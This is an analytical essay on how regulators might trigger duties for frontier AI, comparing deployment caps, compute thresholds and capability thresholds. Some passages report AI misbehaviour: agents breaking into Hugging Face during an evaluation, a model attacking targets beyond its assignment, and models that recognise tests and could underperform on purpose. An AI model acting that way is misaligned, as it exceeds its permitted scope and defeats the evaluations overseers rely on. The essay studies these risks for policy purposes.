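# Deployment caps and capability thresholds as triggers for regulating frontier AI

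## What triggers regulation, and what a staged exemption is

Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Laws that deal with it seldom treat every developer or model alike. One statute may cover both a small model that a university trains for its students and a model that millions of people consult daily, and legislators usually want lighter duties for the university. They therefore set a threshold below which a developer has few duties, perhaps just filing a registration form. A developer above the threshold may have to run safety tests, report accidents, or wait for a regulator's permission.

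The *trigger* is the measured quantity, and its value, at which the heavier duties begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of the quantity. One of the report's examples is the US Fair Labor Standards Act. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the Act's coverage threshold for enterprises and so is exempt from its record-keeping duties. A small business can be exempt for years, then become subject to these duties as it grows.

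A *staged exemption* lets an operator work under lighter duties as long as it stays within stated limits. To go beyond them, it needs *full authorisation*, which is a regulator's approval, after a complete review, to operate without those limits. Some triggers only add duties, while the limit in a staged exemption stops growth until the regulator approves it. Under wage law, for example, a shop whose sales pass $500,000 must start keeping records but can carry on trading. If the same figure were the limit of a staged exemption, the shop would have to hold its sales there until an inspector had reviewed its books and agreed to let it grow.

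For AI, the limit in a staged exemption could be a *deployment-volume cap*, a maximum number of users, queries, units sold or running agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own). It could also be a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability measured by testing.

### Four things a trigger can measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers for AI into four kinds, and each has a precedent in some older field of regulation.

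| What the trigger measures | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| The cost of building the model | Computation used in training | The US Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
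| The model itself | Test scores at finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, checked in a laboratory |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU |

The Clean Air Act doesn't quite fit its row, because tons of pollutant seem to measure harm more than expense. The other precedents fit well enough.

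Of the possible triggers for regulation, Bommasani and colleagues like developer size least. The Chinese company DeepSeek built highly influential models as a small firm, and OpenAI and Anthropic also had few employees compared with established corporations when the group wrote in 2025. A rule based on company size could miss all three and cover a large manufacturer that was only trying out AI.

Regulators have usually based triggers on a model's development cost, nearly always through a *compute threshold*, which is an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Compute is attractive because engineers can count it and can estimate it before training starts. But image models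 need far less of it than text models, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of performance. Developers have also been shifting computation from training to the time when the model answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Training compute also doesn't indicate how many people will use the finished model. Bommasani and colleagues would therefore keep compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

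They find the remaining two kinds, properties of the model and impact, more promising because these are closer to regulators' worries about misuse by malicious people and harm from wide adoption. They have practical reservations about both kinds.

### Three practical tests

To compare triggers, Bommasani and colleagues ask when the quantity becomes known, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

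Possible triggers for regulation become known at different times. A developer plans its training compute in advance, learns test results only once the model exists, and learns the number of users only after release. A trigger that is known early gives the developer time to prepare. A late one also makes some duties impractical, because a regulator can hardly require careful handling of training data if the developer first learns that it is covered after the model has gone on sale.

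Measurement can fail because the thing is hard to measure or because nobody has agreed on a method. Users are harder to count than they sound. In *Drawing Lines* (2023), an essay for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Rishi Bommasani pointed out that people mostly used these models through other companies' products. Adding up the users of all those products would treat a person practising Spanish on Duolingo and a person using a tool at Morgan Stanley as equal units of impact.

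Test results are relatively easy for outsiders to check, since a second laboratory can in principle run the same tests. Checking training compute requires access to whoever runs the data centre, and the size of a training dataset may be impossible to observe at all. The California group also warns, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not.

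User numbers are a late trigger if the regulator uses them to sort models already on the market, because a model must gain users before the regulator can act. A cap partly solves this problem. The regulator can announce the cap before release, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can track the number of users and turn away new customers to stay under it. A cap doesn't help with duties that apply during training. It also fails for models with *open weights*, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run them, because the developer can't turn users away.

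### Matching the trigger to the purpose

The California group's default is to choose the trigger that fits the rule's purpose, and these tests come second. If legislators want to shelter young companies, a threshold based on headcount or revenue makes sense. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, the threshold should be based on evaluations of that ability. If they are concerned about large-scale disruption from a technology that everyone has adopted, a measure of impact fits best. When the best-fitting trigger is too hard to measure, they may have to use a proxy, as governments did when they chose training compute to stand in for capability, misuse and downstream harm all at once.

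This principle is demanding for deployment caps. A count of users fits a rule about widespread disruption almost by definition, but it doesn't naturally fit a rule against helping someone build a weapon, where one user may be enough. Anyone who proposes a cap to prevent weapons-building has to defend the number of users as a proxy for that risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how risk, capability and compute thresholds relate. A *risk threshold* directly sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI risk threshold might require that a model raise the probability of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by no more than a given number of percentage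 points. Risk thresholds are the most principled kind but the hardest to apply, because nobody can yet reliably estimate such probabilities for AI. Capability is easier to test but is an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute is a proxy for capability, so it tracks risk even less directly.

In the scheme Koessler and colleagues propose, compute serves as the first filter, and capability thresholds are the main trigger for extra safety measures. Risk thresholds help people decide where to set the capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues state explicitly that the three are not substitutes.

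Their account does not treat deployment caps separately, but it does suggest how a cap could affect risk. They stress that risk also depends on how many malicious people can use a model, how skilled and willing those people are, and how well society has prepared. They add that a company may set its capability thresholds too strictly if it considers only what a model could do and not how likely the harm is, since the people who would do harm may have no access to the model. A cap limits how many people can use the model without changing its capabilities, so how much it lowers risk depends on who is kept out.

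### Three jobs for a volume limit

"Volume limit" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one does not carry over to the others.

A limit can determine which developers are covered without restricting their growth. The policy writer Dean Ball has drafted a statute in which a developer meets a threshold when it averages 25 million monthly active users in the United States over twelve months, counting users across similar products and affiliated companies together. A developer with 24 million users could grow as fast as it likes, but would take on new obligations when it met the threshold. Ball's draft also uses capability thresholds, which are part of its definition of a developer's "safety and security framework."

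A limit can also hold down harm while the regulator collects test results and accident reports. The cap in a staged exemption does this. Nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous, so the regulator keeps exposure small by forbidding deployment above the cap.

Lastly, a limit can be a safeguard for a model that testers have already found dangerous. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, reserve the most capable systems for vetted organisations, with identity checks, usage logs, and the power to revoke access. They assign systems to that tier mainly on the basis of tests for dangerous capabilities. Such a restriction cannot replace a capability threshold, because it starts only after someone has applied the threshold.

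### Could a cap stand in for a capability threshold?

Suppose a regulator can count how many people use a model but can't reliably measure what the model can do. To limit harm while evidence comes in, it could let a new model operate under light duties up to a fixed number of users and require full authorisation above that number. It is an open question whether this cap would give roughly the same protection as a capability threshold.

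The supposition is fair. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its regulatory approach on the assumptions that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that nobody understands the risks of frontier AI well. But if the supposition holds, the regulator may have little to review when the developer reaches the cap and applies for full authorisation. If the tests are no better by then, the decision has to rest on what the period of limited use revealed, which won't include any dangerous ability that nobody used.

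A limited search found no published proposal that recommends this arrangement for frontier AI, leaving aside the FRONTIER Act, which comes up later with the rules on who may use an exemption. Such a proposal may still exist, and several proposals contain parts of the arrangement.

The proposal closest in spirit came from the negotiations over the EU AI Act. Two weeks after Bommasani's essay, Stanford CRFM (2023) offered negotiators a compromise with two tiers. Every commercial provider would publish basic information about its model. Providers whose models had shown significant impact on society would also have to undergo outside audits, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and report harmful events. The group's suggested proxies for impact included the number of paying customers, the total number of users across all products built on a model, and the number of queries. It left the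 specific figures to the EU's AI Office. A tier based on scale was also under discussion in Brussels, since Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) urged lawmakers to reject a proposed category of "general purpose systems at scale". According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), the final Act instead uses compute as its default criterion and keeps reach only as a factor regulators may consider. The Stanford thresholds would have determined which providers had the extra duties, but a provider that crossed them would not have needed permission to keep growing.

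Some proposals for controlling AI chips would cap use and require permission to continue. *Keep the Future Human* describes metered licensing, in which an authority permits a fixed amount of training or inference (running a finished model to produce answers), after which the user must get new permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence. Metered inference is close to a cap on queries, since every answer uses computation. But the meter measures only the chips' work and doesn't show how many people the model serves. If the permitted amounts are small, the result is something like continuous relicensing rather than one thorough review at a known size.

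Other schemes also start narrow and widen later, but they limit who can use a system rather than how many people can. Toh and Jain would give a system that has not yet been shown to be safe the narrowest access its tier allows, or move it up a tier until its developer supplies the evidence. Something similar happened in 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but, at the US government's request, launched it as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release. This looks much like a staged exemption followed by authorisation. However, OpenAI had briefed the government on the models' capabilities before the preview began, so missing information about them was not the reason for the restriction, or at least not the only one.

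*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most direct published objection to relying on volume alone. It argues that the context in which people use a model does not usually reveal enough about the model's risks to define a regulated category by itself. The paper accepts that some models may do harm in proportion to their number of users, and that the case for strict regulation of those models gets stronger as they gain users. A regulator who wants to cap deployment therefore needs to know which harms grow with the number of users.

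## Working out whether the harm grows with use

A deployment cap reduces some harms a great deal and others hardly at all, depending on how the harm changes as use grows. The harm from bad advice grows in proportion to use, so a model with half as many users does about half the damage. A shift in public opinion may not appear until millions of people consult the same model. A single skilled attacker could cause a catastrophe with a model that has only a few thousand users. A model can also do damage from inside its developer's own network before it has any customers, and a cap on customers would not prevent that.

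### Harm that adds up over many uses

Suppose a chatbot occasionally gives a wrong answer about medicine doses. The harm to expect is then

expected harm = uses × rate × severity

where the rate is the fraction of uses that go wrong and the severity is the average damage when one does. Say that one answer in 100,000 leads somebody to take a harmful dose, and that each user asks ten questions a day. With 10,000 users the chatbot harms about one person a day. With 100 million users it harms about 10,000.

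A cap reduces this harm in proportion to the number of users, but it reduces the benefit equally. If most answers are useful, the ratio of good to harm is the same at 10,000 users as at 100 million, so the chatbot doesn't get worse when it passes the cap. A cap still makes sense for these harms because nobody knows the rate at first. If the rate turns out to be one answer in 1,000, a chatbot with 10,000 users will harm 100 people a day while people are finding that out, and a chatbot with 100 million users will harm a million a day.

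Bias can follow the same pattern. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of a model that reinforces gender stereotypes when it helps people with creative writing. Each stereotyped story does a little harm, so the total harm grows with the number of stories. The severity is much harder to quantify than that of a poisoning, so a regulator could say that a cap cuts the harm by a factor of ten without being able to say how large the harm was.

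The formula also works only if the rate of harm stays the same as use spreads, which it may not. The first 10,000 users of a new system might be mostly programmers who check its answers, while later users include patients who don't. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point about misinformation. Testing a model can show how often it produces false statements, but whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who is using the system, in what setting, and whether the product clearly labels its output as synthetic. Harm can therefore grow faster than use, and a regulator who scales up the figures from a trial may underestimate it.

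### Harm that appears only at scale

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort safety evaluations into three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects society, the economy and the environment. They argue that some harms show up only in the third layer, after large-scale deployment. One of their examples is "algorithmic monoculture", in which so many people rely on the same system that their ideas and writing become more alike. One novelist who drafts with a chatbot doesn't make a country's literature more uniform, but the effect could become visible if most novelists used the same one.

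Other effects are present from the first user but are too small to detect in a small group. For example, a chatbot might raise support for some policy by half a percentage point among its users. If a researcher compared 5,000 users with 5,000 similar people who don't use it, the margin of error on the difference would be about two percentage points, four times the size of the effect. With 500,000 people in each group, the margin would fall to about a fifth of a point, small enough to detect the effect, but by then the chatbot might have enough users to tip a close referendum.

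A cap can be very good at preventing a harm that occurs only at scale, because it keeps use small. But for the same reason, regulators can't tell from a clean record in a staged exemption's trial period whether the harm will occur once use grows.

Harm from dependence grows more with a model's share of some activity than with its total number of users, so two deployments that count the same under a user cap can carry different risks. Ten thousand users scattered over a continent would mostly cope if their chatbot failed for a day. If the 10,000 included every pharmacist in a small country, and the pharmacists no longer kept reference books, the same failure could leave patients there without medicine.

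### Can reach alone cause a catastrophe?

Röttger and colleagues treat both these kinds of harm as risks from *reach*, the number of people who directly interact with a model. They are concerned with models that gradually shape what people know and believe. A politically biased model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asked about it. A model that reflects American habits might make other cultures a little more American and serve people outside the United States less well. Each conversation seems inconsequential, but the effects could add up over millions of users.

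They argue that these risks differ in kind from capability risks. A model can be biased without being at the technological frontier, so an older, weaker one can do this damage if enough people use it. The damage also comes from ordinary use, whereas weapons and cyberattacks are more closely tied to people who mean harm. Regulators would need different methods to find and reduce it. They note that many of the duties in the EU's draft code of practice would suit either kind of risk, but that attacking a model to expose its weaknesses and protecting its parameters from theft mainly address dangerous capabilities. A law could therefore cover a model because of its user count but give its developer some duties that have little to do with the harm from wide use.

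They write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", although risks from reach are almost certainly doing harm already. If they are right, a user count would at most serve to trigger regulation of moderate harms, and a regulator could rely on capability thresholds to address catastrophic risks.

The claim is plausible for the biased chat assistants the study considers, but it is less secure as a general rule because of what the study excludes. It excludes labour market disruption, since that comes from AI in general and the EU AI Act regulates particular models. It excludes people who only see or are affected by the results of a model's work, because counting them would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model. It also excludes models in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of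 how to count users, but critical settings are where one would look for a catastrophe caused by a widely used, unremarkable model.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system to allocate intensive care, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of a serious breakdown. If the hospitals use unrelated systems, about one breaks down on a typical day and its neighbours take the patients. If they all use the same model and the breakdowns come from faulty updates, nothing happens on most days, but about one day in 1,000 every hospital fails at once. The average number of breakdowns is the same in both cases, so the formula for expected harm gives the same answer if each breakdown counts equally. But the second case is far worse, because no working hospitals are left to help. The model doesn't need to be good at building weapons or breaking into computers for this to happen.

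The claim may also depend on the word "alone", since capability alone doesn't cause a catastrophe either. Somebody has to run the model. According to the AI Act's recitals, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. I think the study is good evidence that capabilities and reach don't always go together, so a count of users can't replace a test for dangerous abilities. It is much weaker evidence that a widely used model of modest ability can do only moderate harm.

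### One catastrophic misuse by one user

For a weapon of mass destruction, the question is whether the model reaches even one person who can and will use it that way. If each user has the same independent probability p of being such a person, then among n users

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The same formula gives the chance of at least one dangerous answer in n queries, with p as the probability per query.

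Suppose that one user in a million is a capable attacker, and that a developer admits users at random.

| Users admitted | Expected number of attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 100 million | 100 | practically certain |

If a cap is already low, making it ten times lower makes it about ten times less likely that an attacker is among the users. But if a model is cut from 100 million users to 10 million, an attacker is still almost certain to be among them. A cap that relies on chance to exclude attackers must therefore be far below the number of people who use a popular chatbot.

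Even a 1% chance may be too high. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of one amounts to an expected loss of 1,000 lives from a model small enough for light rules, assuming that an attacker who gains access succeeds. The cap also applies to each model separately. If a regulator exempts 50 equally dangerous models with 10,000 different users each, the chance that at least one of the 500,000 users is an attacker rises to about 39%.

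All of this assumes that users are admitted at random, but attackers seek access. They might sign up early, apply under several names, or buy accounts from people who already have them. Suppose, in the same proportions as before, that there are 100 attackers among 100 million potential users and the cap stays at 10,000 places. A random draw would admit 0.01 attackers on average, with a 1% chance of admitting at least one. If each attacker is 100 times as likely as anyone else to get in, the expected number rises to 1 and the chance of admitting at least one rises to about 63%. If each is 1,000 times as likely, that chance is over 99.9%.

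Vetting lowers the same number. If identity checks made an attacker a tenth as likely as an ordinary applicant to get a place, the developer could admit 100,000 people and still keep the chance near 1%. These multiples are illustrative, but they show that choosing users carefully can matter more than limiting how many there are.

A cap on the number of users also doesn't limit how many requests each user can make. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, a single user who sends 5,000 such requests has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

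### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

To use the second formula for a model's own failures, a regulator needs p, the probability that a query produces the dangerous behaviour. A test with 1,000 queries will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to predict such failures from a test in which none occur.

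Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a model's answers vary, so it may refuse a request once and comply on another try. An ordinary test records a pass when the model refuses, but the same request might succeed once in 1,000 tries. They call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. It differs greatly between requests, and much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest values. To calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer, they multiply together each query's own chance of passing safely and subtract the result from 1, rather than using one p for all queries.

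The forecast then goes as follows:

- Draw a sample of requests, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. In most of the experiments this meant calculating how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which is much cheaper than generating thousands of answers.
- Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
- Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores. If Q(n) is the score that only one request in n exceeds, the line is log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b, where a and b are the constants found by the fit.
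- Extend the line to the size of the planned deployment and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In effect, the forecaster measures how much worse the worst request in 1,000 is than the worst in 100, and uses that difference to project how bad the worst in 100,000 will be.

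For their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write many requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of trials, with samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, forecasts for the single most dangerous request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more worrying errors because they give a developer false confidence.

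They also tested the method on behaviour that no attacker had asked for. They gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, like those a business writes when building a product, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does on a real task.

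Accuracy to within a factor of ten is impressive for an event that did not occur in the test, but it leaves a wide margin for setting a cap. If the forecast is one dangerous answer in ten million queries, the true rate could easily be one in a million. The experiments also stopped at deployments about 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at that scale, but checking it would have been too expensive.

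More seriously, they assumed that requests in deployment would resemble those in the test, and that attackers would not adapt to what they learned about the model. This again treats requests as random draws. A regulator can use the method to predict what would happen with more of the same use, but it is much less useful for predicting what a determined person looking for a weakness would find. It might suit a staged exemption better as a running check. Jones and colleagues suggest something similar, in which a developer could update the forecast as queries came in and estimate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk.

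Later work has run into similar limits. *Deployment simulation* has a new model continue the openings of real past conversations before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that records of real use that only developers have give the strongest evidence about how a model will behave, and that a public collection of conversations was a much weaker substitute. Past conversations may also fail to reveal dangers that come with a model's new abilities. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's version of the technique loses resolution when events are rare enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to study rarer events. Researchers make deliberately unsafe versions of a model, so that harmful answers become common enough to count, and then use the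 results to estimate the probability of such answers from the original. An outside regulator would need the developer's cooperation for some of these methods, and a count of users would not supply the missing data.

### Harm that needs no customers

A developer usually runs a model internally before selling access, to test it, write code or do research. A cap on customers, however low, does not limit this *internal deployment*, because it adds no customers. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cap on running agents might limit such activity if the law counted agents inside the company as well as those used by customers.

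Software that copies itself is even harder to control by limiting quantity. Suppose a malicious program, written with a model's help or run by a model, doubles its number of copies every hour. One copy becomes more than a billion in 30 hours, and 10,000 copies reach a billion only about 13 hours sooner. Limiting the program to a single copy at the start would therefore give defenders about 13 more hours, and the final damage would depend on whether they could stop the spread in that time.

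### When a limit on quantity makes sense

US law on dangerous biological materials makes a similar distinction. Laboratories must normally register with the government to hold *select agents and toxins*, which are materials that could severely threaten public health. They include poisons such as ricin and living pathogens such as Ebola virus. The Code of Federal Regulations' *HHS select agents and toxins* lets a researcher hold a small amount of a listed toxin without registering, such as up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin. It has no such allowance for live viruses or bacteria, though it excludes some pathogens for other reasons, such as when a laboratory has killed them by a validated method.

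A researcher can keep half a milligram of botulinum toxin without being subject to the select agent rules, but the rules cover any quantity of the bacteria that produce it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* extends this coverage to any amount of synthetic DNA or RNA that encodes a working toxin, if a cell or laboratory system can produce the toxin from it.

Regulators can set a limit for a toxin because they can estimate the most harm that a given quantity would do. *The development and use of decision support framework for informing selection*, a paper by researchers at US government agencies and Sandia National Laboratories, describes the method. The researchers modelled the release of a toxin into the air of a crowded public building and its addition to the supply of an everyday food or other consumable. They proposed limits low enough that an attack would expose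 no more than about ten people by inhalation, or 100 by swallowing, to a dose that typically poisons or kills half of those who receive it. The limits thus rest on a judgement about how much harm a laboratory outside the regulatory system may make possible.

No comparable calculation works for a pathogen, because it multiplies. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains that a single microorganism can start a new culture that grows to large volumes within hours or a day. A thief could take an undetectable trace from a vial without changing the number of vials. The Council concluded that counting vials gives "a false sense of security" and recommended that laboratories record which pathogens they hold, where they keep them, and who has access and when.

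A chatbot's dosing errors are like a toxin, because a regulator can limit the damage by limiting the number of uses. Model parameters that an attacker can steal and copy are more like a pathogen, or the genetic material that makes a toxin. So is a working recipe for a weapon, which one user can pass on to thousands of people who never used the model. The comparison is rough, because nobody can yet measure the harm in an average chatbot conversation the way a biologist can measure the lethal dose of ricin.

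The toxin exemption also has a weakness that an AI cap would share. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the limit applies to each lead researcher, not to the institution, so a university with 20 such researchers can hold nearly 20 times the exempt amount without registering. Splitting a deployment among several companies could have the same effect if a cap applied to each company. But before transferring even an exempt quantity of toxin, a supplier must identify the recipient and document a legitimate need, and it must report suspicious activity to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A similar AI exemption would require developers to check who their users were well before their deployments reached the cap.

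## Using a model's capabilities as the trigger

A regulator trying to prevent catastrophic misuse by a single attacker needs to know what a model can do before many people have it, and testing the model against a capability threshold is one way to find out. Most experience with such thresholds comes from AI companies, which have written them into their safety policies and test their own models against them.

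### From a threat to a decision

The developer starts with a threat, such as a small group releasing a dangerous virus, and asks what currently stops such groups. If they can find a virus's genetic sequence online but can't grow the virus, a model that recites the sequence adds little danger, but one that can explain why their cell cultures keep dying might add a lot. The ability that would remove the obstacle becomes the threshold.

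Tests of a model's capabilities vary in cost. Sets of questions with known answers are cheap. It costs more to have biologists or professional hackers probe the model for days, and still more to run a trial in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model and others without it.

Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called *elicitation*. A model that refuses a dangerous question, or answers it badly the first time, may give a much better answer to an attacker who keeps trying. Testers therefore use versions without the usual refusals, give them software tools, allow many attempts, and sometimes train them further on the task.

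Even a thorough test can miss what people later learn to do with a model, so the developer adds a safety margin. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that improvements made after a model's main training run can raise its capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, so these improvements could equal one to two years of progress. A developer that waited for a model to reach the dangerous level without them would probably act too late.

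Suppose biologists judge that a model would be dangerous if it solved 80% of a set of laboratory problems, and that better tools might add 15 percentage points after release. The developer would then add stronger safeguards at 65%. Someone still has to decide whether a real model has reached the threshold, and a score is rarely enough to decide this, because nobody knows how well solving 80% of the problems predicts a successful attack.

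Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two for cyberattacks.

| Threshold | Ability that crosses it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly helping stronger groups, such as teams with experts and moderate funding, to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
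| OpenAI, High | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the search for useful software flaws and their exploitation |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical. A capability threshold can therefore cover internal deployment.

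Words like "significantly" leave a lot to judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a safety report on two new models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2 because CB-2 also requires novel weapons of exceptional severity. A regulator with the same test results might have decided differently.

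### What tests offer that a user count does not

A capability test measures the abilities that make severe misuse possible. A model that can't help anybody grow a virus can't help 100 million users do it, but if a model does have that ability, an attacker may be among its users even under a low cap. The developer also gets the test result before release, whereas under a user cap alone, the regulator might first learn of the ability from an attack.

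However, a model can score below the frontier on general tests and still help with cyberattacks, as Vanschoren (2025) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. He would therefore use two triggers, general capability and results on *safety benchmarks*, which are standard tests for harmful answers and behaviour. To limit costs, only models that reach a set level of capability, or that developers intend for high-risk fields, would go through the most expensive tests.

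Safety benchmarks may not yet be good enough to serve as triggers for regulation. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but notes that many cover only a narrow topic and that many contain questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. He also warns that any fixed set of tests may miss unforeseen dangers, and that expert adversaries may get around it. He therefore wants human experts to attack the models as well, and monitoring to continue after release.

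### Where the tests fall short

Tests can become too easy to measure a model's full capabilities. The evaluation group METR rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not support reliable estimates above 16 hours. Its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", so METR could not say how far the model exceeded that length.

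A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it. Once every new model passes, the developer can no longer use the test to clear models quickly and must turn to slower methods.

The slower methods may also be inconclusive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic code. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered that chance or more than doubled it. By the time the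 results came out, developers had released stronger models than those the novices used in the summer of 2025.

When tests can't show that a model is below a capability threshold, developers have sometimes treated it as if it were above the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had an ability much like CB-1. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It classified the model as Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, shortly before a release that restricted the model's cyber abilities.

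This precaution guards against false reassurance, but it can make the threshold less useful as a trigger. If developers can't rule out the ability in any new frontier model, they will put all of them in the same class. A law could do the same with less effort by covering every model above a certain size. In Astra's case the uncertainty lasted less than a month, which suggests that precautionary classification works best as a temporary measure while testing continues.

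Models can also often tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that can do this could in principle behave well only during tests, or deliberately fail them, though the experiment doesn't show that models do so.

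Testers can respond by making their scenarios more realistic. They can also train the model on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it already had the ability. A safety margin helps less with this problem because it allows for gradual improvement after release, whereas a model that fails on purpose could score below its true ability by any amount.

Anthropic and OpenAI made all of the classifications above for their own models, under rules that they wrote and can change. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

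Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, without being asked to. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Tests like this need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

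That right exists in the EU. From August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to the model, and in extreme cases order a developer to withdraw it (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*). The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November 2026, three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties still depended on what developers declared about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

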